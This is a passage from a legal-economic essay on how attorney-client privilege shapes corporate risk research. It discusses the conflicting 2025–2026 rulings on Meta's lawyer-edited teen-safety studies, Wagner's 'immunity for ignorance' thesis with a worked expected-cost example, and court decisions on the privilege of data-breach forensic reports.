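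The order is weakest where it infers misconduct from an effort to limit liability. Defence lawyers are supposed to limit their clients' liability, and Williams did not say what evidence the plaintiffs would lose. She also wrote that Meta had "heeded" the advice, but the federal record suggests that the researchers did not change the wording of the MYST proposal. The exception could still apply, because in the District it can apply even when the client's plan fails.

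Documents 1 and 2 are harder to defend as routine, if Williams described them accurately. The lawyers wanted the passage removed because investigators could use it, and nothing in her description suggests they thought it was inaccurate.

Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused on 5 January 2026, telling the company that it could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups that supported Meta in the case, complain that in this second order Williams declined to consider sworn statements from the employees involved. They also quote a new reason she gave, that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud".

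### Why the federal magistrate judge refused

The plaintiffs in the federal litigation told Kang about the D.C. rulings and asked him to reach the same result, but he refused on 12 January 2026.

His order circulates under two dates but is almost certainly a single decision. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported the ruling on 14 January, and the Chamber and NetChoice quoted it later that month. The text that Berman quotes is dated 5 June 2026. Both versions contain the same sentence stating that there had been "no irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence". The June text also describes Meta's production of the documents in the District as imminent, which fits January, just after Williams had refused to reconsider. The later date may be that of a public release.

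The plaintiffs argued that Meta's lawyers had advised spoliation by telling employees to change documents that the company had a duty to preserve. Kang agreed that privilege would not protect such advice if it amounted to spoliation, which California's professional rules forbid lawyers to recommend. So he looked at whether anything had disappeared.

For Documents 1 and 2, Kang concluded that the record showed, at most, a discussion of possible changes. Meta had already produced seven versions of the MYST study. It confirmed that it still had versions of the proposal from before the lawyers' advice, though it had never produced them. A researcher had written that the language was "ultimately" not modified.

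The two disputed chat messages in Document 3 concerned the redesign of the study, and neither mentioned editing or deleting anything. Earlier versions of the study's working documents survived in Google Vault, an archiving service, but again Meta had not produced them.

The slides in Document 4 did change after the lawyers suggested edits. Meta had kept the earlier slides but had not produced those either.

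In each case Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions. The plaintiffs could then compare them with the later ones and use the changes at trial "however they see fit". He kept the lawyers' advice privileged on the condition that the drafts existed and that Meta handed them over. If it did not, he wrote, "a fundamental premise" of his ruling would be missing. He therefore denied the plaintiffs' request without prejudice, so they could make it again. He also allowed them to come back if the four documents became public in another court.

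Berman points out that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence is consistent with this approach. It permits sanctions only when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it.

Kang attributed the disagreement with Williams partly to the Ninth Circuit's standard of proof, which is stricter than the District's. The judges also considered different questions. Williams asked whether the lawyers had given the advice to obscure Meta's liability, while Kang asked whether evidence had gone missing. The surviving drafts would probably have defeated a spoliation claim under either standard.

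The judges also had different evidence. Kang questioned both sides and considered sworn statements from the employees in the chats. The Chamber and NetChoice quote Meta's account of that evidence, which was that counsel had never advised the employees to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". This denial is narrow, because it covers data and findings but not the wording of a proposal or the text of a slide. Kang found that the lawyers had suggested changes to the slides.

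Comparing drafts works well when a lawyer edits an existing report. If a sentence about harm is in the March version but not the April version, a jury can see that somebody removed it. The comparison works less well for Document 3, because the earlier versions may show what the researchers had planned to ask before the redesign, but not what teenagers would have answered.

The plaintiffs also needed some luck to get the drafts. Meta had the earlier versions but did not produce them until the parties were disputing messages that Meta considered privileged. If Meta had originally withheld those messages from the District, the plaintiffs might not have known which drafts to ask for.

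The states kept pressing for the lawyers' messages. Kang took the same approach in his later order on a slide deck, which the Daily Journal dates to 18 May 2026. The deck may be the one discussed in Document 4.

### The Los Angeles ruling

On 15 January 2026, three days after Kang's order, a Los Angeles state court handling a separate group of California lawsuits against social media companies also refused to apply the exception to the four documents. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, the court considered additional evidence from both sides and found nothing to show that Meta had destroyed or concealed research.

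Its rule is broader than Kang's and protects advice on how to direct and publish research unless the company destroys or conceals the evidence. A plaintiff may tell the jury what the research found, how the company described it, and that the company did not make it public, but she may not obtain the legal advice that "may have motivated the client's decision-making regarding research".

This rule protects the advice in Document 3 more directly than Kang's reasoning does, because it expressly covers a study's future direction. But it could mislead a jury. Meta could explain a redesign as an ordinary business decision, and the plaintiffs could not use the lawyers' messages to contradict that explanation unless the court found that Meta had waived the privilege.

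### The Chamber of Commerce's argument and the appeal in the District

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, for a writ of mandamus, which would have required Williams to reverse her decision. The Chamber and NetChoice filed their brief supporting Meta on 26 January 2026.

They object mainly to the idea that advice becomes misconduct if it obscures a company's liability. Any advice that reduces legal risk might make a future claim harder to prove, so very little of a company lawyer's work would be safe under that test. They cite a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that a note saying "this is negligence" can help the other side even if one employee was only using the word loosely. In their view, lawyers may keep giving such warnings after a lawsuit begins, as long as the company meets its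 discovery duties.

They also object to the reason Williams gave in January. They say she never connected the internal messages to a misleading public statement, and a message can be relevant to a claim of consumer fraud without having helped anyone commit the fraud. If relevance were enough, a plaintiff could defeat the privilege just by alleging fraud.

This second objection is strong because the exception depends on how the client used the lawyer's advice, and the passages the two groups quote from Williams's second order do not explain how this advice helped Meta deceive its users. The complaint about procedure also has some merit, since it is hard to see what Williams would have lost by reading the employees' statements before she ruled.

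The brief's description of the advice as routine is less convincing. Most of its examples concern imprecise wording, such as an employee who writes beyond what she knows. That may be a fair comparison for the slides in Document 4, but not for advice to remove a passage because investigators could use it, or to block a study because of the risk in lawsuits. The brief also warns that a weaker privilege would lead companies to censor their internal communications, but according to Meta's former researchers, lawyers were already asking them to do this under the existing privilege.

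On 16 July 2026 the Court of Appeals refused to intervene because it saw no adequate basis for relief in the record before it. The test it applied is very hard for the party seeking relief to meet. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), Meta would have won only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that the company used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud.

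The decision left Williams's orders in force but did not endorse her reasoning. An appeal court can think that a trial judge was probably wrong and still conclude that the error was not indisputable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) likewise describes the outcome as a holding that Williams's expansion of the exception "was not clear and indisputable error". The dispute also gave Meta more time. Williams's original deadline for producing the documents was 30 October 2025, more than eight months before the appeal court ruled.

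### Business advice from a lawyer

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal litigation, took a different approach in August 2026. At a trial before her, four states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risk that teenagers would become addicted to Instagram and Facebook. The states wanted Jason Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher, to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta asked the judge to exclude his conversations with lawyers as privileged.

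She declined to do so in general and said she would consider each communication separately. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her as saying that lawyers "cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk". In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is mainly giving business advice, which the federal primary-purpose test does not protect. She sided with Meta on one exhibit, which she thought was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion.

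If she is right, many plaintiffs will not need the crime-fraud exception. Williams had assumed that the four documents were privileged, and the argument before Kang was about whether the exception applied. But if a lawyer's comments on a study are business advice, they are not privileged, and a plaintiff can obtain them without proving wrongdoing.

Gonzalez Rogers made these remarks from the bench about Sattizahn's testimony, not the four documents. Meta would have a good argument that those documents pass her test. According to Williams, the lawyers explicitly mentioned investigations and lawsuits when they told researchers what to change, which makes the advice look like legal advice. In the District, the same words were the main evidence against Meta, so a lawyer's explicit mention of litigation may strengthen a privilege claim in California but weaken it in the District.

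Gonzalez Rogers also explained what a plaintiff can use when a lawyer's message is privileged. Suppose a researcher writes a report, a lawyer tells him in a privileged message to change it, and the company publishes a revised version. The message can stay secret, but the researcher may tell the jury what the original report said, as long as its content was not itself a legal matter. This resembles Kang's solution, except that it relies on the researcher's memory instead of an archived draft. It could help when the draft no longer exists, although a witness's memory is easier to attack than a document.

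David Levine, a law professor in San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that letting witnesses describe their research without revealing legal advice could help keep the issue from reaching an appeals court. He called the line between legal and business advice a "judgment call" on which reasonable people could differ.

Meta pointed out that Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts apply a different standard from federal ones. She had her own doubts about him as a witness, because most of his relevant work concerned virtual reality and the states were suing over social media.

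### The settlement and the review of Meta's privilege claims

The trial also exposed problems with how Meta had been claiming privilege. According to Law360 Pulse's *GC Cheat Sheet*, the federal judge told Meta in August that one of its in-house lawyers was absolutely wrong about what counts as privileged and should take an ethics course. Atkins (2026), in *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*, reported that on 24 August the states asked the judge to make Meta review all its privilege claims again, arguing that it was "logically impossible" for Meta to have described the wrong standard in only one document.

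Two days later, Gonzalez Rogers approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states. At the hearing, she questioned the lawyers about its details and raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Thousands of individuals and school districts were still suing after the settlement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had made a similar complaint in November 2022, while suing Meta for monopolisation. It said Meta had conceded that more than half of the privilege claims in a sample were unfounded. A federal judge in Washington ordered Meta to review 2,500 more claims. Law&Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession* reports that these were less than 1 percent of Meta's claims, so Meta had claimed privilege more than 250,000 times in that case. The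 dispute did not concern research on teenagers, but it suggests that Meta was claiming privilege too broadly well before the rulings on the four documents.

In November 2025, Hughes and Yuan wrote in *Meta's US discovery battles over classified documents continue to grow* (2025) that the fight over alleged efforts by Meta's lawyers to cover up research might force the company to produce tens of thousands more documents. The first large correction in the social media litigation came in early 2026. By March, Meta had dropped its privilege claims over 73,841 documents, months after the period for gathering factual evidence had ended. The plaintiffs announced that they would seek sanctions, according to Atkins in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (2026).

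Meta replied that it had reviewed the documents voluntarily and that they were a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million it had produced. That fraction, about 3 percent, is a poor measure of how reliable Meta's privilege claims were, because the documents should be compared with the number Meta had withheld.

By early September, after the settlement, the judge had called some of Meta's redactions in trial exhibits "entirely inappropriate", and lawyers for injured users asked her to appoint a special master. The lawyers said nobody could trust Meta to check its own privilege claims, according to Atkins (2026), in *MDL Attys Want Special Master To Vet Meta Privilege Claims*. On 22 September the judge ordered Meta to review 300 documents again.

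Before that order, the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". As evidence, they cited hats that Instagram had given to the team responsible for teenagers' accounts. The hats were embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege in privilege logs (Atkins, 2026). They suggest that the team talked about privilege often enough to joke about it, but they do not show that any particular claim of privilege was false.

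Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge, is the special master for the much larger review that Meta accepted in October. Meta rereads the documents itself, at 20,000 a week, and has to finish by the end of 2026. Segal checks a sample of the documents Meta still wants to withhold, whereas the special master in the Minnesota tobacco case ruled on whole categories of documents.

In a motion filed on 13 November 2026, the plaintiffs said Meta itself had so far found that it had wrongly withheld or redacted about 93 percent of the documents, according to Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026). Segal had also found that Meta should release more of the documents it still considered privileged. The plaintiffs had received tens of thousands of new files three months before the next trial, which they said was more than a year and a half later than the court's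 timetable required.

The plaintiffs asked Gonzalez Rogers to tell the jury about Meta's conduct and to limit how far Meta could contest the use of the new evidence. Meta called the motion "nothing more than a litigation tactic" that turned routine disputes into an advantage at trial. Its lawyers told the judge they had acted in good faith.

The 93 percent figure comes from Meta's opponents, although they were describing the company's own decisions. It covers only the documents Meta had reviewed so far, which may not be typical of the rest. It also counts a document with one improper redaction the same as one that Meta withheld entirely. Meta was rereading the files after a judge had rejected its view of the law, so some of its original privilege claims may have been honest mistakes. Even so, an error rate near this level means that a plaintiff could not have relied on Meta's privilege log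 to learn what the law protected.

It also matters for the January rulings in California, where Kang and the Los Angeles court both protected the lawyers' advice on the understanding that plaintiffs could get the research itself. A company that wrongly withholds thousands of documents may be withholding research drafts and findings along with legal advice. The reported results do not show how many of the released files concerned research on teenagers.

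### What a plaintiff can obtain under each approach

The running app from earlier shows how much the choice of court matters. Suppose that after the injured runner sues, a company lawyer tells the researcher to remove the 6 percent figure from her draft report. She does, and complains about it to a colleague in a chat message.

Under Williams's approach, the runner can obtain the chat message if she shows probable cause to believe that the company used the advice to obscure its liability. The jury would then learn that a lawyer had asked for the change and why.

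Kang would give her both drafts but not the part of the message that reveals the advice. She could then prove that the figure was in the report and disappeared after the lawsuit began. If the company had overwritten the first draft, she would have a strong argument for seeing the advice too. The Los Angeles ruling leads to much the same result, since the runner could comment on the change but not ask what the lawyer had said about it.

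Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, the researcher could testify that her first draft contained the figure. The runner could also see the lawyer's comment if its main purpose was to give business advice. Even if the comment was privileged, the runner might be able to show that a lawyer had been involved. Meta had to produce viewer data for its trial exhibits, and similar data might show that a lawyer had opened the draft the day before the figure disappeared.

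If the lawyer instead steps in earlier and persuades the researcher not to ask users about injuries, there may be no earlier draft to compare, and there is no 6 percent figure for anyone to remember. No court could then tell the runner how many users would have reported an injury. The researcher could still testify that she had planned to ask. Williams's approach, and perhaps Gonzalez Rogers's, could also give the runner the message that explains why the researcher didn't.

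## Why firms shield or avoid risk research, and what discovery can still reach

A company that expects opponents to use its research in court can keep the results confidential or do less research. Privilege makes confidential research less risky for the company. Its effect on product safety depends on what the company does with the results and what it would have done without privilege.

### The case for confidentiality

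Defenders of confidentiality point out that companies can usually decline to study a risk, and may do so if any bad result will become evidence against them. Privilege lets a company ask frankly whether a product is dangerous and, if it is, fix it before more people get hurt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice add that the protection must be predictable, because a company has to decide whether to consult a lawyer before it knows how a court will treat the conversation. They also complain that discovery costs fall mainly on corporate defendants, who may settle weak claims to avoid the expense.

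Polinsky and Shavell (2012) give an economic version of the argument in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, which compares requiring firms to disclose what they know about a product's risks with letting them choose. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use what the firm knows. But firms gather more information when they may stay silent about bad results, and this could make voluntary disclosure the better rule overall. Privilege concerns disclosure to opponents in court rather than to customers, but the incentive is similar.

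There is some evidence that companies have reason to fear how jurors will treat their risk analyses. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider cases about risky products. They awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. When the company's analysis had placed a higher value on safety, they anchored on that value and awarded more.

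MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that this was unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had decided against an eleven-dollar safety change to the car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Jurors may dislike a company putting a price on injuries more than they dislike it studying them. Viscusi also found in *Punitive Damages* that award sizes varied with how the analysis was presented at trial. The experiments do not show how jurors would treat a company that found a harm and promptly fixed it.

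### The case against it

Critics answer that a company can learn of a harm in confidence and then not fix the product. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties* argues that privilege was meant to protect candour "in service of truth" and that Meta uses it to hide the truth. The essay alleges that Meta's lawyers buried the findings of Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which people who cut their time on Facebook became less depressed, anxious and lonely. The essay is advocacy. It calls on bar associations to investigate Meta's lawyers, and it states several disputed allegations as facts. But the critics' general argument does not depend on those allegations, since a company keeps its privilege whether or not it fixes the product.

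Some American states have tried to encourage companies to look for their own violations. By the end of 1996, at least 18 had created a privilege for environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with environmental law. Some also gave companies immunity for violations they found, disclosed and corrected. Arlen and Kraakman (*Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, 1997) concluded that the audit privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing.

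Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that a company can reduce by doing those things. A company that did all of them would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation caused harm of 50 and the authorities detected half of all such violations, the company would pay 100 when caught, or 50 on average. Their analysis is mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, so it applies only partly to product research. But it does suggest rewarding companies for acting on what they learn, which privilege alone does not do.

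### Wagner's argument that companies choose ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argues that the law rewards companies for not researching the risks of their products. She writes about products whose harms, such as cancer, may take decades to appear. A plaintiff must offer scientific evidence that the product can cause an injury like hers. If the manufacturer has not done the research, probably nobody has, and the claim fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".

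A manufacturer that does test faces what she calls a "penalty for knowledge", because a bad result may give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Some courts offer a "state-of-the-art" defence to manufacturers that tested as thoroughly as the science of the time allowed, but plaintiffs can often choose a court that does not recognise it. Even where the defence exists, a company whose testing falls slightly short loses it, and the plaintiff can still use the bad results.

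Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers may be unable to establish exactly how a result in mice applies to people, but someone could have run the mouse test. She argues that courts wrongly hold both kinds of uncertainty against plaintiffs. The manufacturer is better placed to do basic tests because it knows what is in the product and can change the design before selling it.

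She reported in 1997 that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. The figure fits her argument but can't show how much of the gap came from fear of lawsuits, since testing also costs money and regulators often did not require it.

Economists have been more hopeful about strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell find that under this rule firms no longer gain by hiding risks. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) similarly claims that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information. Wagner objects that this claim assumes injured people can get the evidence somewhere else. If a plaintiff cannot prove that the product hurt her, the manufacturer pays nothing under strict liability either.

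Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a blog post critical of this line of scholarship, replies that plaintiffs and their allies can sponsor studies. It adds that drug makers must test their products extensively and that one epidemiological study rarely settles whether a product causes a disease. This reply is more convincing for drugs and widely used chemicals than for an app, because outsiders cannot switch off its reminders for half the users and compare injuries.

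Wagner acknowledges that her argument is weaker for harms that appear at once, such as injuries from a collapsing ladder, or that leave a distinctive mark, because those are easier to trace without the manufacturer's help. Teenage depression has many possible causes, so lawsuits over social media are more like those over the toxic chemicals she discusses. Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

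### A company decides whether to run a study

An invented example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose the running-app company has not yet surveyed its users. There is a 30 percent chance that its reminders cause injuries, and changing them would cost $60,000. If the reminders are harmful and the company leaves them alone, it will pay damages of $50,000, or $150,000 if plaintiffs can prove it knew.

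A study would show for certain whether the reminders cause injuries. It would also help the company improve the app, a benefit worth 2 more than the study costs. The company wants the lowest expected cost, so it will not change the reminders without a study, because the change would cost 60 and avoid expected damages of only 15.

| Company's choice | What it does if the reminders are harmful | Expected cost |
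|---|---|---|
| Open study | Repairs for 60, because damages would be 150 | 0.3 × 60 − 2 = 16 |
| No study | Pays 50 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| Shielded study, 5% chance of exposure | Does not repair, because damages average 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 150 = 55 | 0.3 × 55 − 2 = 14.5 |
| Shielded study, 50% chance of exposure | Repairs for 60, because damages would average 100 | 0.3 × 60 − 2 = 16 |
| No study, with damages of 60 for failing to test | Pays 60 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |

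With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the company runs the shielded study and leaves the reminders unchanged even if it learns that they cause injuries, which is the outcome critics of confidentiality fear. With a 50 percent chance, the company would repair reminders it knew were harmful, but studying them now costs 16 and not studying costs 15, so it stops studying. Its users are no safer than before. The company gives up the study once the chance of exposure passes about 6.7 percent, the point at which the shielded study also costs 15.

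If damages for an untested product rise from 50 to 60, not studying costs 18, so the company switches to studying and repairing, which costs 16. But this works only if courts do not count a secret study as a test. If the company could prove that it had tested while withholding the result, a shielded study with a 5 percent chance of exposure would still cost 14.5, less than repairing. If courts treated an undisclosed study as no study, average damages would rise to 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 150 = 64.5, and the company would repair.

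The result depends heavily on the gap between damages of 50 and 150. If the company paid 100 whether or not it knew, ignorance would cost 30 and a study followed by repair would cost 16, so the company would have no reason to hide anything. The cost of repair also matters. If changing the reminders cost 40, the company would do it even if its research stayed completely secret, since 40 is less than the lowest damages.

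Whether weaker secrecy leads a company to repair a harm or to stop studying it depends on the study's other benefits. If they were worth 4 instead of 2, an open study would cost 14, less than the 15 for no study. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 percent would then make the company keep studying and repair the reminders. Weaker secrecy is therefore less likely to end research at a company that needs it to run its business than at one that would study harm only out of concern for its users.

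The example also leaves out an argument for confidentiality, which is that research can hurt a company even when it acts on the result. Suppose that repair costs 40, but an open finding of harm would also let people already injured win another 20. An open study would cost 0.3 × (40 + 20) − 2 = 16, more than the 15 that ignorance would cost, so the company would not do the study. A shielded study with a 5 percent chance of exposure would cost 0.3 × (40 + 0.05 × 20) − 2 = 10.3, so the company would study and repair. Secrecy would protect future users but make it less likely that people already injured by the reminders would be compensated.

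Finally, repair is not always worth its cost. Spending 60 to prevent harm to users would be wasteful if that harm totaled only 50. The repair makes sense for society only if the harm is above 60, which is plausible when many injured people never sue.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Wagner's proposed reform resembles the higher damages for failing to test. A plaintiff would have to show that the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, that she had been exposed to the product in a normal or foreseeable way, and that she had suffered serious harm that might be linked to it. The court would then presume that the product caused her injury unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The manufacturer would have to make its minimal research public to avoid the presumption, so a secret study would not help. A company that tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune from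 suit. Wagner would give manufacturers five to ten years to prepare.

The reform would not remove every reason to stop looking for risks. Wagner notes that a company with a worrying preliminary result might hesitate to go beyond the minimum, particularly since early tests can give false alarms.

Other scholars propose more direct ways to get the missing research done. Lahav (2020), in *The Knowledge Remedy*, argues that plaintiffs cannot afford the studies they need and that defendants often gain by limiting such studies or not running them. She asks how judges can respond when the knowledge they need does not exist. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on Lahav's proposal and wants companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, a wrong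 against the public, so that nobody would have to prove an injury first.

Juries already sometimes punish companies for failing to study their products' risks. In the American breast-implant lawsuits, two-thirds of the verdicts for plaintiffs included punitive damages, and Wagner thinks the manufacturers' failure to test influenced the jurors. But a company deciding whether to run a study cannot predict such a verdict well, and most plaintiffs without scientific evidence never reach a jury.

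### What a court can still obtain

Suppose the company did run the survey, or began to, and the injured runner sues. The material her lawyers can get in discovery depends on how the company handled the survey.

If the general counsel commissioned the survey from an outside firm, the runner's lawyers can still question the product team and get records that exist apart from the survey, such as usage logs, customer complaints and the text of the reminders. The outside firm is harder to question, because federal rules normally bar a party from questioning a consultant whom the other side hired for litigation and will not call as a witness. But the report still exists, and a judge may later decide that it was ordinary business research. The company or a future owner could also waive the privilege. Disclosure may come too late for this runner if her case has already ended.

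If employees merely copied a lawyer on their messages about an internal survey, a plaintiff's lawyers can get the survey from the company, and perhaps from a vendor that worked on it. But if the plaintiff settles before the company corrects an invalid claim of privilege, she may never see the research.

When a lawyer has the 6 percent figure removed from a finished draft, the runner may still recover it from an earlier version, an email attachment, a vendor's computer or the researcher's testimony. An expert can also recalculate it from the raw answers. The figure is lost only if the drafts and data are gone and no one remembers it, which is more likely when a company deletes research data on a short schedule, as Sattizahn says Meta did.

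A stopped or redirected study can leave behind a proposal, a budget, a vendor contract and messages about the cancellation. The people who planned it can testify that the company suspected a problem, which may help prove that it should have looked further. The answers users would have given are lost, and a new survey years later may not recover them, because former users may be hard to find or may have forgotten what happened.

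Courts occasionally excuse gaps in plaintiffs' proof when a company has failed to keep records. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri appeals court ruled for people who lived with a plant's chemical releases over eight years, although they could not show exactly what they had been exposed to. The company had failed to record many of the releases. Critics thought the court had abandoned rational analysis, but Wagner reads the decision as a response to a company that made proof impossible by ignoring monitoring and reporting rules. The app company had no duty to survey its users, so the runner could not easily rely on *Elam*.

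Moving files usually changes only where the runner's lawyers have to look, as Philip Morris found in Minnesota. Deleted files may survive in backups, in a recipient's inbox or with a vendor, and employees may remember them. If the company deleted a survey it had a duty to keep, the judge can punish the company and may let the jury assume that the contents were harmful. That could win the runner her case, but the jury still would not learn that the figure was 6 percent, and no doctor or engineer could use the assumption to make the app safer.

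### How restricted access removes leakers and witnesses

Restricting access to a survey does not stop a court from ordering the company to produce it. But each employee who reads the survey might leak it, tell a plaintiff's lawyer what to ask for, or contradict an executive who says nobody knew.

The number of readers can greatly affect the chance of exposure. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing the survey. With 50 readers, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. With 700 readers, it is about 50 percent. In the example above, the company would study in secret at 5 percent but stop studying at 50 percent.

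Employees are not all equally likely to leak, and the few who keep access may be the ones most troubled by the results. Frances Haugen, for example, worked in the division whose discussions Meta later closed to other staff. Cutting the number of readers by 90% may therefore reduce the risk of a leak by much less. If the runner's lawyers can obtain a short access list, they will also know whom to question.

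Witnesses also explain documents that would mean little alone. A cancelled project looks like an ordinary business decision until someone who worked on it disputes the company's reason, as Savage did with Project Horton. If a company shows one team the injury reports and another team the data on reminders, perhaps nobody can testify about how the two are connected. The law partly allows for this. Freeman Law's *Willful Blindness and Corporate Liability* notes that a corporation may be liable based on its employees' collective knowledge. A plaintiff still has to find the employees who know each part.

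### Why an unasked question leaves less than a privileged memo

Suppose the general counsel's memo states that 6 percent of users aggravated an injury and advises the company on its legal risk. The runner may never see this memo, but a judge could read it or order its release. Many confidential memos by tobacco lawyers eventually became public.

If nobody runs the survey, the company has no results to list, preserve or produce. Losing the privilege would expose the lawyers' advice against the survey, but not what the survey would have found. If a manager rejected the idea in conversation, only the people who were there can describe what was said.

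A question left out of a survey is even harder to notice. The company can comply fully with the court's order by handing over the whole survey, with 10,000 complete responses about motivation and satisfaction. The responses include no reports of injuries because the survey didn't ask about them. The company might then cite the survey as evidence that users are happy with the reminders. To show why that is misleading, the runner would need an earlier questionnaire or a researcher who remembers the missing question.

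Vague conclusions work differently, because the company does learn something. If the researcher writes from the start that "some users may experience discomfort in certain circumstances", there is no earlier draft with a clearer sentence. An expert could still calculate the 6 percent if the raw answers survive, but it would be harder to prove what management knew. An executive who read only the report could truthfully testify that nobody had told him how many users were hurt. In the worked example, that testimony could reduce damages from 150 to 50.

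Criminal law sets some limit on deliberate ignorance. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that if ignorance were always an excuse, people would have an incentive to commit crimes without finding out the facts that made their conduct criminal. Courts may therefore treat deliberately staying ignorant as knowledge. Freeman Law gives the example of the Bank of New England, which failed to report a customer who withdrew more than $10,000 using several cheques at once. The court held that the bank could not escape conviction by failing to ask whether it had to report the withdrawals.

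The bank had a legal duty to report large transactions, whereas the app company can usually choose whether to survey its users. A prosecutor would also need evidence that the company suspected the answer and avoided it on purpose. An email cancelling the survey might provide that evidence, but there might be no such email if researchers had learned not to propose these surveys.

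## What interviews and data from other industries show about confidential investigations

Defenders of privilege predict that companies will investigate risks more frankly if their opponents cannot get the results. Cybersecurity offers a way to check this, because lawyers often run the investigation after a company is hacked. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020.

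For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people who work on confidential investigations. They found that lawyers trying to keep investigations confidential often left companies with a poorer record of what had gone wrong. Much of what the lawyers did was a response to court rulings that had made legal privilege less certain.

### The rulings on data-breach reports

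In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million customers of the American bank Capital One. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate at the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained how the attacker got in, which defences had failed and what the bank should fix. The law firm received it first, then shared it within the bank. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), many employees outside the legal department received copies, as did external auditors and regulators.

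Customers sued Capital One and asked for the report, which the bank said was protected as work product. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020. He found that Capital One would have commissioned the report even if it had not expected lawsuits, according to Sidley's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant that covered this kind of work. A district judge upheld the order a month later, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020).

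Clark Hill, an American law firm, tried to put more distance between itself and its investigators. After hackers attacked the firm, a former client, the Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, sued it for failing to protect his information. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), the firm argued that its outside litigation lawyers had hired the security consultants, Duff & Phelps. Judge James Boasberg rejected both the work-product and the attorney-client claims, according to Pastore, Dembosky and colleagues (2021), in *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports*. Bloomberg Law's *Clark Hill Must Give Forensics to Client After Cyberattack* (2021) reports that he rejected the work-product claim because the firm would have commissioned much the same report anyway. He also thought that the firm had really wanted the consultants' security expertise, not legal advice.

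Other companies have kept their reports confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues compare the rulings and list eight factors that courts have considered, including who hired the investigators, who paid them and who read the reports.

| Case | Facts that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | The retailer ran two investigations, one for the payment-card companies and one for its lawyers | The lawyers' investigation stayed protected |
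| Experian (2017) | Mandiant's earlier work for the company was separate, and the company's response team saw only a redacted report | Protected |
| Capital One (2020) | The bank already had a contract for similar services, and dozens of technical employees received the report | Disclosed |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside counsel hired the investigators, but the firm shared the report with IT staff and the FBI | Disclosed |
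| Rutter's (2021) | The investigators worked alongside the company's IT staff and sent it the report directly | Disclosed |

The courts had good reason to look past the contracts, because otherwise a company could turn any engineering report into a legal one with a lawyer's signature. The Circuit Rider, a lawyers' journal, describes one court as asking whether assisting counsel was "what the consultant actually did". But under this approach, a company weakens its claim when it gives the report to the engineers who could use it, because a report that only lawyers read looks more like legal advice.

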